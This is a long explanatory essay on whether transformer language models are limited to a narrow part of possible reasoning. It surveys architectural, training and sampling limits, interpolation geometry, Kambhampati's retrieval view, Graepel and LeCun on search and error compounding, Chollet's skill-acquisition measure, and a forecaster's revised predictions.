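# Are transformer language models limited to a narrow part of possible reasoning?

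## What the claim says and what it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all of today's models share one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. These models now hold conversations, write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and researchers disagree about what that shows. Some think that such models, however large, can only ever cover a restricted part of the reasoning that is possible. Others think the restrictions come from training and change with every generation of models, or that any remaining restriction makes no practical difference. They disagree partly because the claim that transformers are limited can mean several things, at least one of which is trivially true.

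### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads determine which tokens are relevant to which others, and then a feedforward network does much of the arithmetic for all the tokens at once. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

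The computation depends on the model's weights (or parameters), numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024). The weights start out random. In pretraining, which produces a base model, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each position, a training procedure compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because software can score the attempts automatically.

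A forward pass has the same number of layers whether the question is 2 + 2 or the sum of two 20-digit numbers. This limits the model when each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one. The model can get around this limit with chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces before its answer and that becomes part of its input. In column addition, it can write the ones digit and the carry, then the tens digit and its carry, and so on. The sum then gets twenty or more forward passes, whereas an immediate answer would get very few. Amii's *Chain of Thought Explained* points out that intermediate tokens like these are one way to increase computation without training a bigger model.

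Google researchers showed in 2022 that they could get models to solve problems that had seemed beyond them just by prompting them for intermediate steps. Developers now train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought without such a prompt. These models followed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1 (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

### Three limits that look alike from outside

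The disputed claim, called the narrowness claim here, is that transformer language models can reach only a restricted part of possible reasoning, even when developers scale them up with more weights and more data. "Reasoning" has no agreed definition in this debate. The online essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives a workable one, which is thinking carefully and precisely, step by step, and being able to do so in novel situations. Most of the disagreement is about whether the models can do this in novel situations.

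The narrowness claim could be about any of three nested sets of procedures. The largest, A, contains every procedure that some setting of the weights would carry out. T contains the procedures in A that training arrives at. S contains the procedures in T that the trained model uses when somebody gives it a problem.

The claim could mean that the transformer architecture itself limits reasoning, whatever the model's weights. Theorists study this by ignoring training and asking what a transformer could compute if its weights could be set to any values. The answer depends heavily on whether the model must answer immediately or can produce a chain of thought first, so any claim about a limit of transformers should specify which. Computer scientist Daniel Hsu pointed out to Quanta Magazine that a proof of impossibility shows only that no transformer can solve a problem perfectly in every case.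 A transformer may still solve many particular cases.

A limit of training concerns procedures that are in A but not in T. Some setting of the weights would carry out such a procedure, but training never finds it. For example, the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) left a model with under 1% accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers. A method that starts with written-out intermediate steps and gradually removes them during training produced a model that scored 100%, so suitable weights evidently exist even though standard fine-tuning did not find them.

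If the limit is one of sampling, the procedure is in T but not in S, meaning that the model has learned it but mostly does not use it. The best-measured parallel is only an analogy, because it concerns facts rather than procedures. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports that researchers at Google Research and the Technion estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95 to 98% of the facts they tested, but that the models failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. An ordinary quiz would have counted those facts as ones the models did not know.

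A wrong answer by itself is compatible with all three limits. It shows that the model did not use a working procedure on that occasion, under that prompt, and no number of wrong answers can prove a claim about A. Because the limits call for different remedies, people who agree on every observed failure can still disagree about what to build. An architectural limit calls for a new design or a longer chain of thought, a training limit calls for other data or another training method, and a sampling limit perhaps calls for just more attempts or a better prompt.

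A right answer is also ambiguous, because the sets contain procedures and many procedures can produce the same answer. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that he suspects reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning. If so, a model could get a whole test right without having learned the general method the test was meant to detect. Researchers can check for this by changing the problem so that retrieval and the general method give different results, but this is hard when the training data include much of what people have written.

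### Narrow compared with what?

"Restricted" needs a comparison. The most literal one is with every function there could be, and here a little counting settles the matter.

A function that assigns yes or no to every string of n bits (zeros and ones) can give either answer for each of the 2^n strings, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. That is 16 for n = 2 and more than four billion for n = 5. A model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits in its weights, so they have at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) different settings. If any random choices in producing the text stay fixed, each setting yields one function, so the model can compute at most that many functions. Chain of thought does not raise this limit, because the weights also determine the intermediate text.

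Put n = 50, about the length of six typed characters. There are then 2^50, or roughly 1.13 × 10^15, possible inputs, and the share of functions that the model can realise is at most

2^(1.6 × 10^13) / 2^(1.13 × 10^15) ≈ 2^(−1.11 × 10^15),

which is one divided by a number of more than 300 trillion digits. Almost everything is out of reach. In fact the functions outnumber the settings from n = 44 onwards, and a thousand times as many weights would only move that point to n = 54.

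The same limit applies to any finite reasoner, including a brain. Even on a generous estimate of 10^15 connections storing 16 bits each, the functions outnumber the brain's possible settings from n = 54. Few of the functions beyond this limit involve reasoning in any ordinary sense. Almost all of them have no pattern, so the shortest description of one is about as long as its full table of answers, which takes up about 140 terabytes for n = 50. The model's weights take up 2 terabytes, so they cannot encode every such table, but this is not evidence about whether language models can think.

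A comparison with human reasoning is more interesting, but the human standard is unclear. In October 2026 Thore Graepel, one of the main creators of the Go program AlphaGo, published an essay arguing that language models do not reason, because they keep no explicit record of their beliefs that anyone could inspect and update, do not separate knowledge from its use, and often make up their explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto replied that all of this is true of people as well, and asked whether he himself counted as reasoning, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). Graepel answered that people reason poorly unaided, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud responded that a language model with similar tools should then count as reasoning too.

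Duvenaud's argument seems stronger. Comparing a bare model with a scientist who has a notebook, a library and colleagues confuses what a reasoner can do alone with what it can do with help. A fair test gives such help to both or to neither. The tasks that come to mind are also biased, because people feel that any general intelligence should manage what they find easy, and that what defeats them should not count. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions, a game with simple rules. People find it extremely hard to play in their heads, but nobody takes this as proof that human reasoning is narrow.

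The remaining comparison, and the one with practical consequences, is with the reasoning that science and paid work require. Its result can differ from that of the comparison with humans. A model might lack some ability that every child has and still do most of what a laboratory needs, or it might match a typical adult on every puzzle and never produce a new theory. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August 2026 just after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive. But he doubted that the models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have solved far more problems. He had no crisp classification of the problems that suit them, so he could not say where the limits of a restricted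 region in mathematics lie, if there is one, and he expected his remarks to date quickly.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Much of the evidence for narrowness consists of results in which a model does well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones, which are called "out of distribution". A model's training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the examples it was trained on. A problem is out of distribution in a given feature, such as length, combination of steps, rules or subject, if the training examples never or almost never have the same value for that feature.

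People often leave out the "stated respect", and "out of distribution" then has no clear meaning. Suppose a model has trained on sums of numbers with up to ten digits, and the test is a 20-digit sum. The test is out of distribution in length but familiar in operation, notation and digits. If the chosen feature is the exact problem, then nearly every ten-digit sum is new as well, since there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Anyone who chooses the feature after seeing the result can classify any test as familiar or unfamiliar. "Language models fail out of distribution" then becomes unfalsifiable, because any success can be explained by classifying the problem as in distribution. The difficulty is worse for models trained on a large part of the internet. In a note added to the essay on generality 18 months later, its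 author knew of no good account of what is in or out of distribution for such models.

One way to define the limit is to draw a single boundary around all the training data. On this view, models interpolate between known examples and cannot get beyond them. These terms are still in use. Budd and Scarfe (2026) trace their essay, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, to a talk in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ranked creativity in AI in three tiers: interpolation, extrapolation and invention.

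In the standard geometric definition of interpolation, each example is a point in space, with one coordinate for each number that describes it (for an image, the brightness of each pixel). The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. A new point counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

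Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this boundary is useless for the purpose. They start from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. As a rough guide, that is some eleven trillion examples at d = 100, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. So many are needed because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. The outermost 1% of the radius holds 2% of a disc's area, but 63% of the volume of a ball in 100 dimensions and over 99% in 500. A new point is therefore nearly always more extreme than all the earlier ones in some direction, even when it comes from the same source.

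The same pattern appeared in real data. Balestriero and colleagues examined three standard image collections using the 512-dimensional internal representation of a trained image classifier. When they kept ten randomly chosen dimensions, 90 to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. When they kept thirty, between 0 and 14% did. Yet classifiers do well on test images of this kind, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes a model fail.

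Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but objects to the choice of space. He found that the internal activity of small image classifiers could be compressed to four or eight numbers while keeping the classifier's accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create this impression falsely. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the others, but common methods for drawing the corners in two dimensions hide this. The preserved accuracy weakens their objection, because the few remaining numbers evidently carried what the classifier needed. But the hull still doesn't work as a boundary, because bending the coordinates changes which points lie between which others. The same image can be an interpolation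 in one description and an extrapolation in another, even though the model behaves the same way.

These experiments used image classifiers. For text, where the choice of coordinates is even less obvious, the hull is if anything a worse guide. LeCun's doubts about language models do not depend on the hull. 机器之心 reported that he praised Graepel's essay because real reasoning must involve search, which he thinks the models lack. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, closeness to the training examples did predict accuracy. Closeness comes in degrees, so an experimenter can use it without classifying tests as inside or outside the hull. They can choose one feature, such as the number of digits in a sum, and measure how fast accuracy falls as the test moves away from the training range.

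## The case that language models are confined

The narrowness claim is older than the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against the idea that neural networks could explain human thought. They observed that people who can think one thought can also think related ones, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

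A machine that manipulates symbols by rules is automatically systematic. If it represents loving as a relation with two slots, and either name can fill either slot, then it can represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary." A neural network is not guaranteed to be systematic, because some settings of its weights handle one of these sentences and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that other settings would handle both, but argued that the systematicity would then be either an accident or the result of the network merely implementing a symbol system.

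Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument mostly supports a limit of training rather than of architecture. They admitted that a network can implement systematic procedures, but objected that nothing in its design favours them. The transformer's design favours them somewhat more, because its attention heads can copy information from any position in a text to any other. This makes it easier to treat a name the same way as subject and as object, though nothing forces the weights to do so. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a language model should solve some problems but fail on variants that anyone who understood the originals would find no harder.

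### Retrieval in place of reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is one explanation of where such holes would come from. A reasoning model is a language model with some further training and, as he told Quanta Magazine, "no extra magic". Pretraining makes a network good at continuing text in ways that resemble its training data. He argues that it is harder for such a network to accurately describe the steps to a solution than to guess the solution, so its chain of thought is probably not an accurate description. He compares the intermediate tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory. They change the context, and the right context makes the model more likely to produce something that looks like a worked solution and is often correct.

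Several experiments support part of this argument, that the text a model writes is not a faithful record of its computation. In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct intermediate text still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal causal effect on the answer. In 2024, a group at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

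These results don't show that the underlying process is retrieval. If anything, the result with dots counts against that view. A row of dots contains nothing related to the problem, so it is hard to see how it could help the model retrieve anything, but it does give the network more positions at which to compute. The other results are compatible with reasoning that happens inside the forward passes and is poorly reflected in the text. People who solve a problem by reasoning also give false accounts of how they did it.

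If Kambhampati is right, models should fail on problems that need more steps than their training has prepared them for. He calls this limit the inference horizon, and he thinks Apple researchers exposed it in their 2025 puzzle study. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that those failures came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. Kambhampati's view also implies that progress should be fastest in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks supply a training signal, and so far it has been.

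He concedes that newer models can solve a wider range of problems, though the gains are uneven. When Quanta Magazine asked him about OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, he answered, "We are in wondrous times." He still maintains that most of the time the models have probably not learned the algorithm for a task and instead draw on a growing stock of examples. This is a limit of training that more data can extend, but on his account each extension requires more examples.

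If language models work by "approximate retrieval", how narrow their limit is depends on what "approximate" means. A model that could retrieve 1,000 different steps and chain any twenty of them could produce 1,000^20, or 10^60, chains and would hardly be confined, whereas a model that only retrieved whole solutions and changed the numbers would be. The term covers both models, so unless the people who use it say how far a retrieved solution may differ from its sources, it is consistent with any success or failure.

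### Move 37 and the need for search

Thore Graepel and Yann LeCun think that language models lack a mechanism that no number of examples can supply. Graepel's essay *Don't be fooled*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2026, builds on Move 37, the most famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo played it in Seoul in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move put a black stone on the fifth line, where professionals considered it almost wasted. In 机器之心's retelling, the commentators were at a loss and some people suspected a bug. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

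AlphaGo chose Move 37 by combining a policy network with a search through a tree of thousands of possible continuations. The policy network had learned from human games to predict what a strong player would do, and it gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. The search found that the move led to a better position. Many people remember the move as a flash of machine intuition, which Graepel calls the biggest misunderstanding about AlphaGo.

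The search could do this because of how it divided its effort. In their 2016 paper on AlphaGo in *Nature*, David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues describe a rule that repeatedly explores the move m with the highest value of

Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N / (1 + n(m)).

Here Q(m) is the average evaluation of the continuations explored after m, P(m) is the policy network's probability for m, N is the number of explorations from the current position, n(m) is the number of those that began with m, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly or that the search has explored little. For an untried move with P = 0.0001, the bonus is 0.01c after 10,000 explorations and 0.1c after a million. It keeps growing until the search tries the move, so a low probability from the policy network can delay a move but doesn't rule it out. If the continuations then turn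 out well, Q rises and the search explores the move more.

Search alone would not have been enough either. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second in 1997 and looked six to eight moves ahead, but Go has far too many continuations for that approach. Graepel claims that language models have only the policy network's half of the combination. In his view, a chain of thought runs the same next-token prediction for longer before the answer and adds no independent mechanism for testing what it proposes.

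LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a similar point in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika: "There's no search in a pure LLM." He accepts that some systems reason through search, by having a language model generate many candidate sequences and a separate network pick the best, but he no longer counts them as pure language models.

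Move 37 is a good example of a limit of sampling. AlphaGo's policy network gave the move a probability of one in 10,000, so anyone who drew 10,000 moves from it would have had a 63% chance of drawing Move 37 at least once. They would still have needed a way to recognise it as a good move. Recognising good steps matters much more when a solution needs several unlikely ones. If a solution needs ten in a row, each with a probability of one in 10,000, complete attempts would succeed on average once in 10^40 tries. With a reliable way to judge each step, about 10,000 tries per step would be enough, or 100,000 in all.

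A language model can write down an idea, test it, reject it and return to an earlier one within one chain of thought. AlphaGo used an ordinary program to record every branch exactly, but a language model has to keep track of branches in text and may lose or misjudge one. The lack of search looks like a limit of the architecture when the model answers immediately, but in a long chain of thought the issue is how reliably the model searches, which training can change.

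If Graepel and LeCun are right, models without an outside search should rarely find solutions that pass through steps that look bad at first. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without help from Lean, a program that checks proofs. This counts against the stronger versions of the search argument. But OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, so outsiders can't tell how much the model searched within it.

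The criticisms that David Duvenaud said also apply to people, such as the lack of an inspectable record of beliefs, have less to do with narrowness. Duvenaud also asked whether Graepel was planning to give a language model the equivalent of pen and paper. The design that 机器之心 describes largely does this. In it, language models suggest approaches to a problem, operate tools and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. A separate judge scores each step by how much uncertainty it removes, and the system updates its beliefs only when the evidence warrants it.

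Another critic told Graepel that the debate was irrelevant, given how much the models can do. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic admitted that the models did not yet meet these tests, but blamed current reinforcement learning rather than the architecture. Only the question about theories concerns the range of a model's reasoning. The other two are about trust, and a system could reach every correct answer through reasoning that nobody can check.

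Graepel told Butcher in October, "More scaling will never give you an auditable reasoning trace" (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). He may well be right, but that also wouldn't show that any problem is out of reach. He has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company, Metis Reasoning, is building the alternative. When Butcher wrote, the company had a prototype but had published no independent benchmarks.

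### Skill and the learning of skill

François Chollet's criticism survives even if models pass every test that anyone has so far set them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles (coloured grids in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples), he distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Only the latter is intelligence in his sense. Skill is weak evidence of it, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Stripped of its weights and technical terms, his measure is an average over tasks of

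generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share of a task's demands that the system could not have learned to meet from its training on that task. If two chess players start with the same negligible knowledge and reach the same rating, one after 500 games and the other after five million, they have equal skill, but on this measure the faster learner is 10,000 times as intelligent at chess. Chollet's formal definition measures the quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would produce certain results. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so in practice the definition guides the design of tests and is not used to calculate scores.

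Applied to language models, the argument is about how much data it takes to get a procedure into T. It doesn't imply that any procedure must stay out, since even a very inefficient learner could acquire every skill with unlimited data. The inefficiency matters when data are scarce, as they are at the start of a new science or in an unfamiliar job. Chollet's view implies that models will do much worse in those settings than their record elsewhere suggests.

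LeCun makes a similar argument. He told Manyika that there are infinitely many questions, and that developers can train a model on the common ones but will always miss a long tail, where a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. People can use a mental model of the world to plan for situations they have never faced. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun pointed out at the September 2025 New York University seminar that people learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours, and asked where his fully self-driving car and his domestic robot were.

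How efficient people look depends on what counts as experience. One of LeCun's slides estimates that a four-year-old has received 1.1 × 10^14 bytes of visual data, compared with 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of text for a language model. He used the comparison to argue that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world, but it also implies that the child has had slightly more data than the model. The 20 hours of driving lessons, likewise, come after many years of seeing and moving. A pretrained model can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. This is impressive if pretraining is treated as the model's childhood and left out of the count, but feeble if pretraining is included. Applying Chollet's formula requires deciding which way to count, and the formula itself can't settle that.

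Chollet revised his view of the models in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles. He acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, and guessed that it did so by searching over possible chains of thought. That guess would put him close to Graepel and LeCun on what earlier models lacked. LeCun calls human intelligence very specialised, not general, and has no doubt that machines will one day match it in all domains.

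### Errors that compound

LeCun has another argument, which is the most mathematical of the group and the easiest to test. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If this probability is the same for every token and independent of what came before, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

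P = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, P is 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 22,000, and it halves roughly every 693 tokens. Halving e through better training only doubles the length at which P reaches a given value. LeCun calls autoregressive models "doomed" in his slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). In posts on X, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

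The algebra is correct, but it rests on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The last assumption matters most. It was plausible for early chatbots. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) illustrates it with a puzzle about the prices of a pen and a pencil, in which the prompt tells the model to answer first and explain afterwards. A model that starts with the wrong price can't then change its answer. But a reasoning model writes its answer last. It can't delete a wrong step either, but it can write that the step was wrong and continue from a corrected version.

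Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose that each token on track has probability e of taking the text off track, and each token off track has probability r of bringing it back. After n tokens, the probability of being on track is

r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)^n.

When r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. Any repair makes the probability level off at r/(r + e). In the table, e stays at 0.001 and n at 10,000.

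| Average number of tokens before a repair | r | Probability of being on track at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99% |

Even a model that needs 10,000 tokens on average to correct a mistake does about 2,000 times better than the formula predicts.

Language models can correct errors in their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion weights and let them continue. Every model corrected some of the errors, including models not advertised as trained to do so. All except DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. R1's result fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens self-correction.

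A planted error may be easier for a model to spot than one it made itself, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the older GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. It hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix.

If some errors can't be repaired, LeCun's formula still applies in a weaker form. At e = 0.001, a model makes about ten errors in 10,000 tokens. If it repairs 95% of them, it makes an average of 0.5 fatal errors and has about a 61% chance of making none. Over 100,000 tokens, that chance drops to 0.7%. Repair only delays the exponential decline unless the rate of fatal errors falls as the text gets longer or something outside the model catches them.

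The independence assumption can fail in either direction, since an error can make later errors more or less likely. They can become more likely when an early error stays in the context. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with an error rate that starts at q and grows to q(1 + c)^(t − 1) by step t, where c measures the influence of earlier errors. With c = 0.001, the rate is 2.7 times as high at step 1,000. That would be worse than LeCun assumed, but the formula is a qualitative sketch that the paper doesn't fit to data.

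*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption of a constant error rate. It collects evidence that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argues that only errors at these key tokens matter. Concentrating the errors in fewer tokens does not by itself make a long text more likely to be correct. If all the errors fall on 900 of 10,000 tokens and the average rate stays at 0.001, each key token has an error rate of about 0.011, and the chance of getting all of them right is 0.004%, about the same as if the errors were spread evenly. The rebuttal works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, but they say they are arguing from supporting evidence and have not fitted the curves.

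The success of chain of thought is the clearest evidence against the compounding argument. On hard problems, a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering does better than one that answers at once, but it would do worse if every extra token only added risk. The argument also applies too broadly, since it would count equally against a person writing a long proof and against the world models that LeCun favours, which predict the consequences of actions and can drift when they do so one step at a time. How serious the problem is depends on the rate of uncorrected errors, which training changes, though LeCun presents the problem as a flaw of the architecture.

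LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence of errors was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But his slides from September 2025, which include the words "assuming independence of errors", still call the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", PPC Land reports.

LeCun has a better case where the output is not text. In a debate with Adam Brown, a more optimistic researcher, covered by The Decoder, he granted that language models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form. But he argued that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, and fails for the physical world. He told Manyika that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of a frame's details are unpredictable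 anyway. He proposes predicting an abstract summary of the scene that leaves those details out. If this version of the narrowness claim is right, a model might write a flawless long proof but will be poor at planning actions in a physical setting it has never encountered.

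## The case that the limits move, or do not matter

People reject the narrowness claim for two reasons. Some accept that language models have limits but attribute them to training data and rewards, so they expect new training to move those limits. Others think reasoning consists of a fairly small set of steps that can be combined endlessly, and that a model that has learned the steps and how to combine them has no limit that matters. On the first view, models should stay strong in some fields and weak in others, depending on what developers train them for, whereas on the second, models should catch up in their weak fields even when developers don't target them.

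### Limits that follow the rewards

During reinforcement learning, software can often score a program or a formal proof in seconds, while a laboratory may need years to test a new theory in biology. Developers can therefore give a model far more practice in programming and mathematics than in most other work, and on the training-limit view this difference explains much of what models do well and badly. Kambhampati would largely agree, but he doubts that the practice produces a general way of reasoning.

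Checking can't be the whole explanation, because models are uneven within mathematics too. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who tracks solutions to the problems Paul Erdős left behind, told Physics World in May 2026 that AI did much better at some types of mathematics than at others. To his knowledge, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. Yet computers can check formal proofs in category theory just as they can in other fields. Perhaps the training data contain fewer suitable problems, or perhaps the field depends more on finding the right definitions than on solving hard problems.

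The boundary has certainly moved. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own. The Olympiad result did not necessarily mean much for research, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. But mathematicians were soon using the models to prove new results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published a formal proof of 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

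Sébastien Bubeck attributes the failures in Apple's puzzle study to a training quirk in obsolete models. If he is right, the study measured the effects of how developers trained one generation of models and revealed nothing about the transformer. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article doesn't describe the quirk or give new scores on the same puzzles, both of which would make his explanation more convincing. But everyone the magazine interviewed, including sceptics, accepted that the newest commercial models may not share the failures of smaller, open ones.

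François Chollet has a less flattering explanation of why limits seem to move. In an August 2024 talk, summarised in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, he argued that developers fine-tune their models against each kind of mistake once it becomes widely known, and that a slightly different prompt can bring the same mistake back. Such patches could never cover all of human reasoning, because there is too much of it. This explains progress on famous trick questions better than progress on open problems in mathematics, where developers had no answer to patch in. One test is whether new failures become harder to find with each generation, as they should if the models are learning something general, or stay about as easy to find, as they should if developers are only patching.

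### One forecaster's change of mind

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, published in June 2024, listed the results that raised doubts about general reasoning in language models and gave numerical forecasts of what would happen next. Models did badly at blocksworld, in which the solver plans how to rearrange coloured blocks, at scheduling trips and meetings, and at Chollet's ARC puzzles. The strongest evidence seemed to be a disguised version of blocksworld, on which even the biggest models scored close to zero. It keeps the logic of the problems but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so having more blocksworld examples should not help.

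The essay also gave a more hopeful explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who thought the models might simply be unreliable. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 15 steps in a row only 46% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 86% of the time. A modest improvement per step would then look like a sudden new ability. But the author added that if GPT-5 showed little improvement on such tasks, Chollet's and Kambhampati's arguments would be stronger.

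Most of the evidence no longer held after four months. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), the author's follow-up, reports that in tests by Kambhampati's own laboratory, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary blocksworld problems (the previous best was 57.6%) and 52.8% of disguised ones (the previous best was 4.3%). On ARC, o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The scheduling evidence had been discredited even sooner, when a commenter pointed out that the paper behind it was full of errors. The author revised every forecast upwards.

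| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| A language model alone solves 85% of ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

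Even some of the revised numbers look cautious. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on 400 public ARC puzzles, at a cost of $6,677 (Willison, 2024). That was just short of a mark the author had thought a language model alone was unlikely to be the first to reach.

This is a good way to change one's mind, but the results mostly removed evidence against general reasoning rather than showing that models have it. On disguised blocksworld, o1-preview still scored 45 points lower than on the plain version. A solver working purely from the rules would show no gap, though people might well show one. The June essay had complained that the disguised problems use English unnaturally (one object can "feast" another) and that a fully scrambled version would be nearly incomprehensible to a human. Scores on visual puzzles are also ambiguous, because Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute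 found that reasoning models could do well on some of them through "surface-level" shortcuts, according to Quanta Magazine. The author also admitted that the forecast about original research came with no test.

The author then looked for positive evidence by testing whether models could work out the rules of small invented scientific domains. They could, up to some level of complexity, but not very reliably. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the author sees no fundamental architectural limit and is 80% confident that language models will eventually do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as most people. For that estimate, the author assumes that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power, and sceptics dispute part of that assumption.

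A review of the first essay, written 18 months later, says that when sceptics name a missing ability, the next generation of models usually has it. This pattern best fits the training-limit view. The jump on disguised blocksworld came with a new kind of training, so it is hard to credit to a general ability that earlier models already had.

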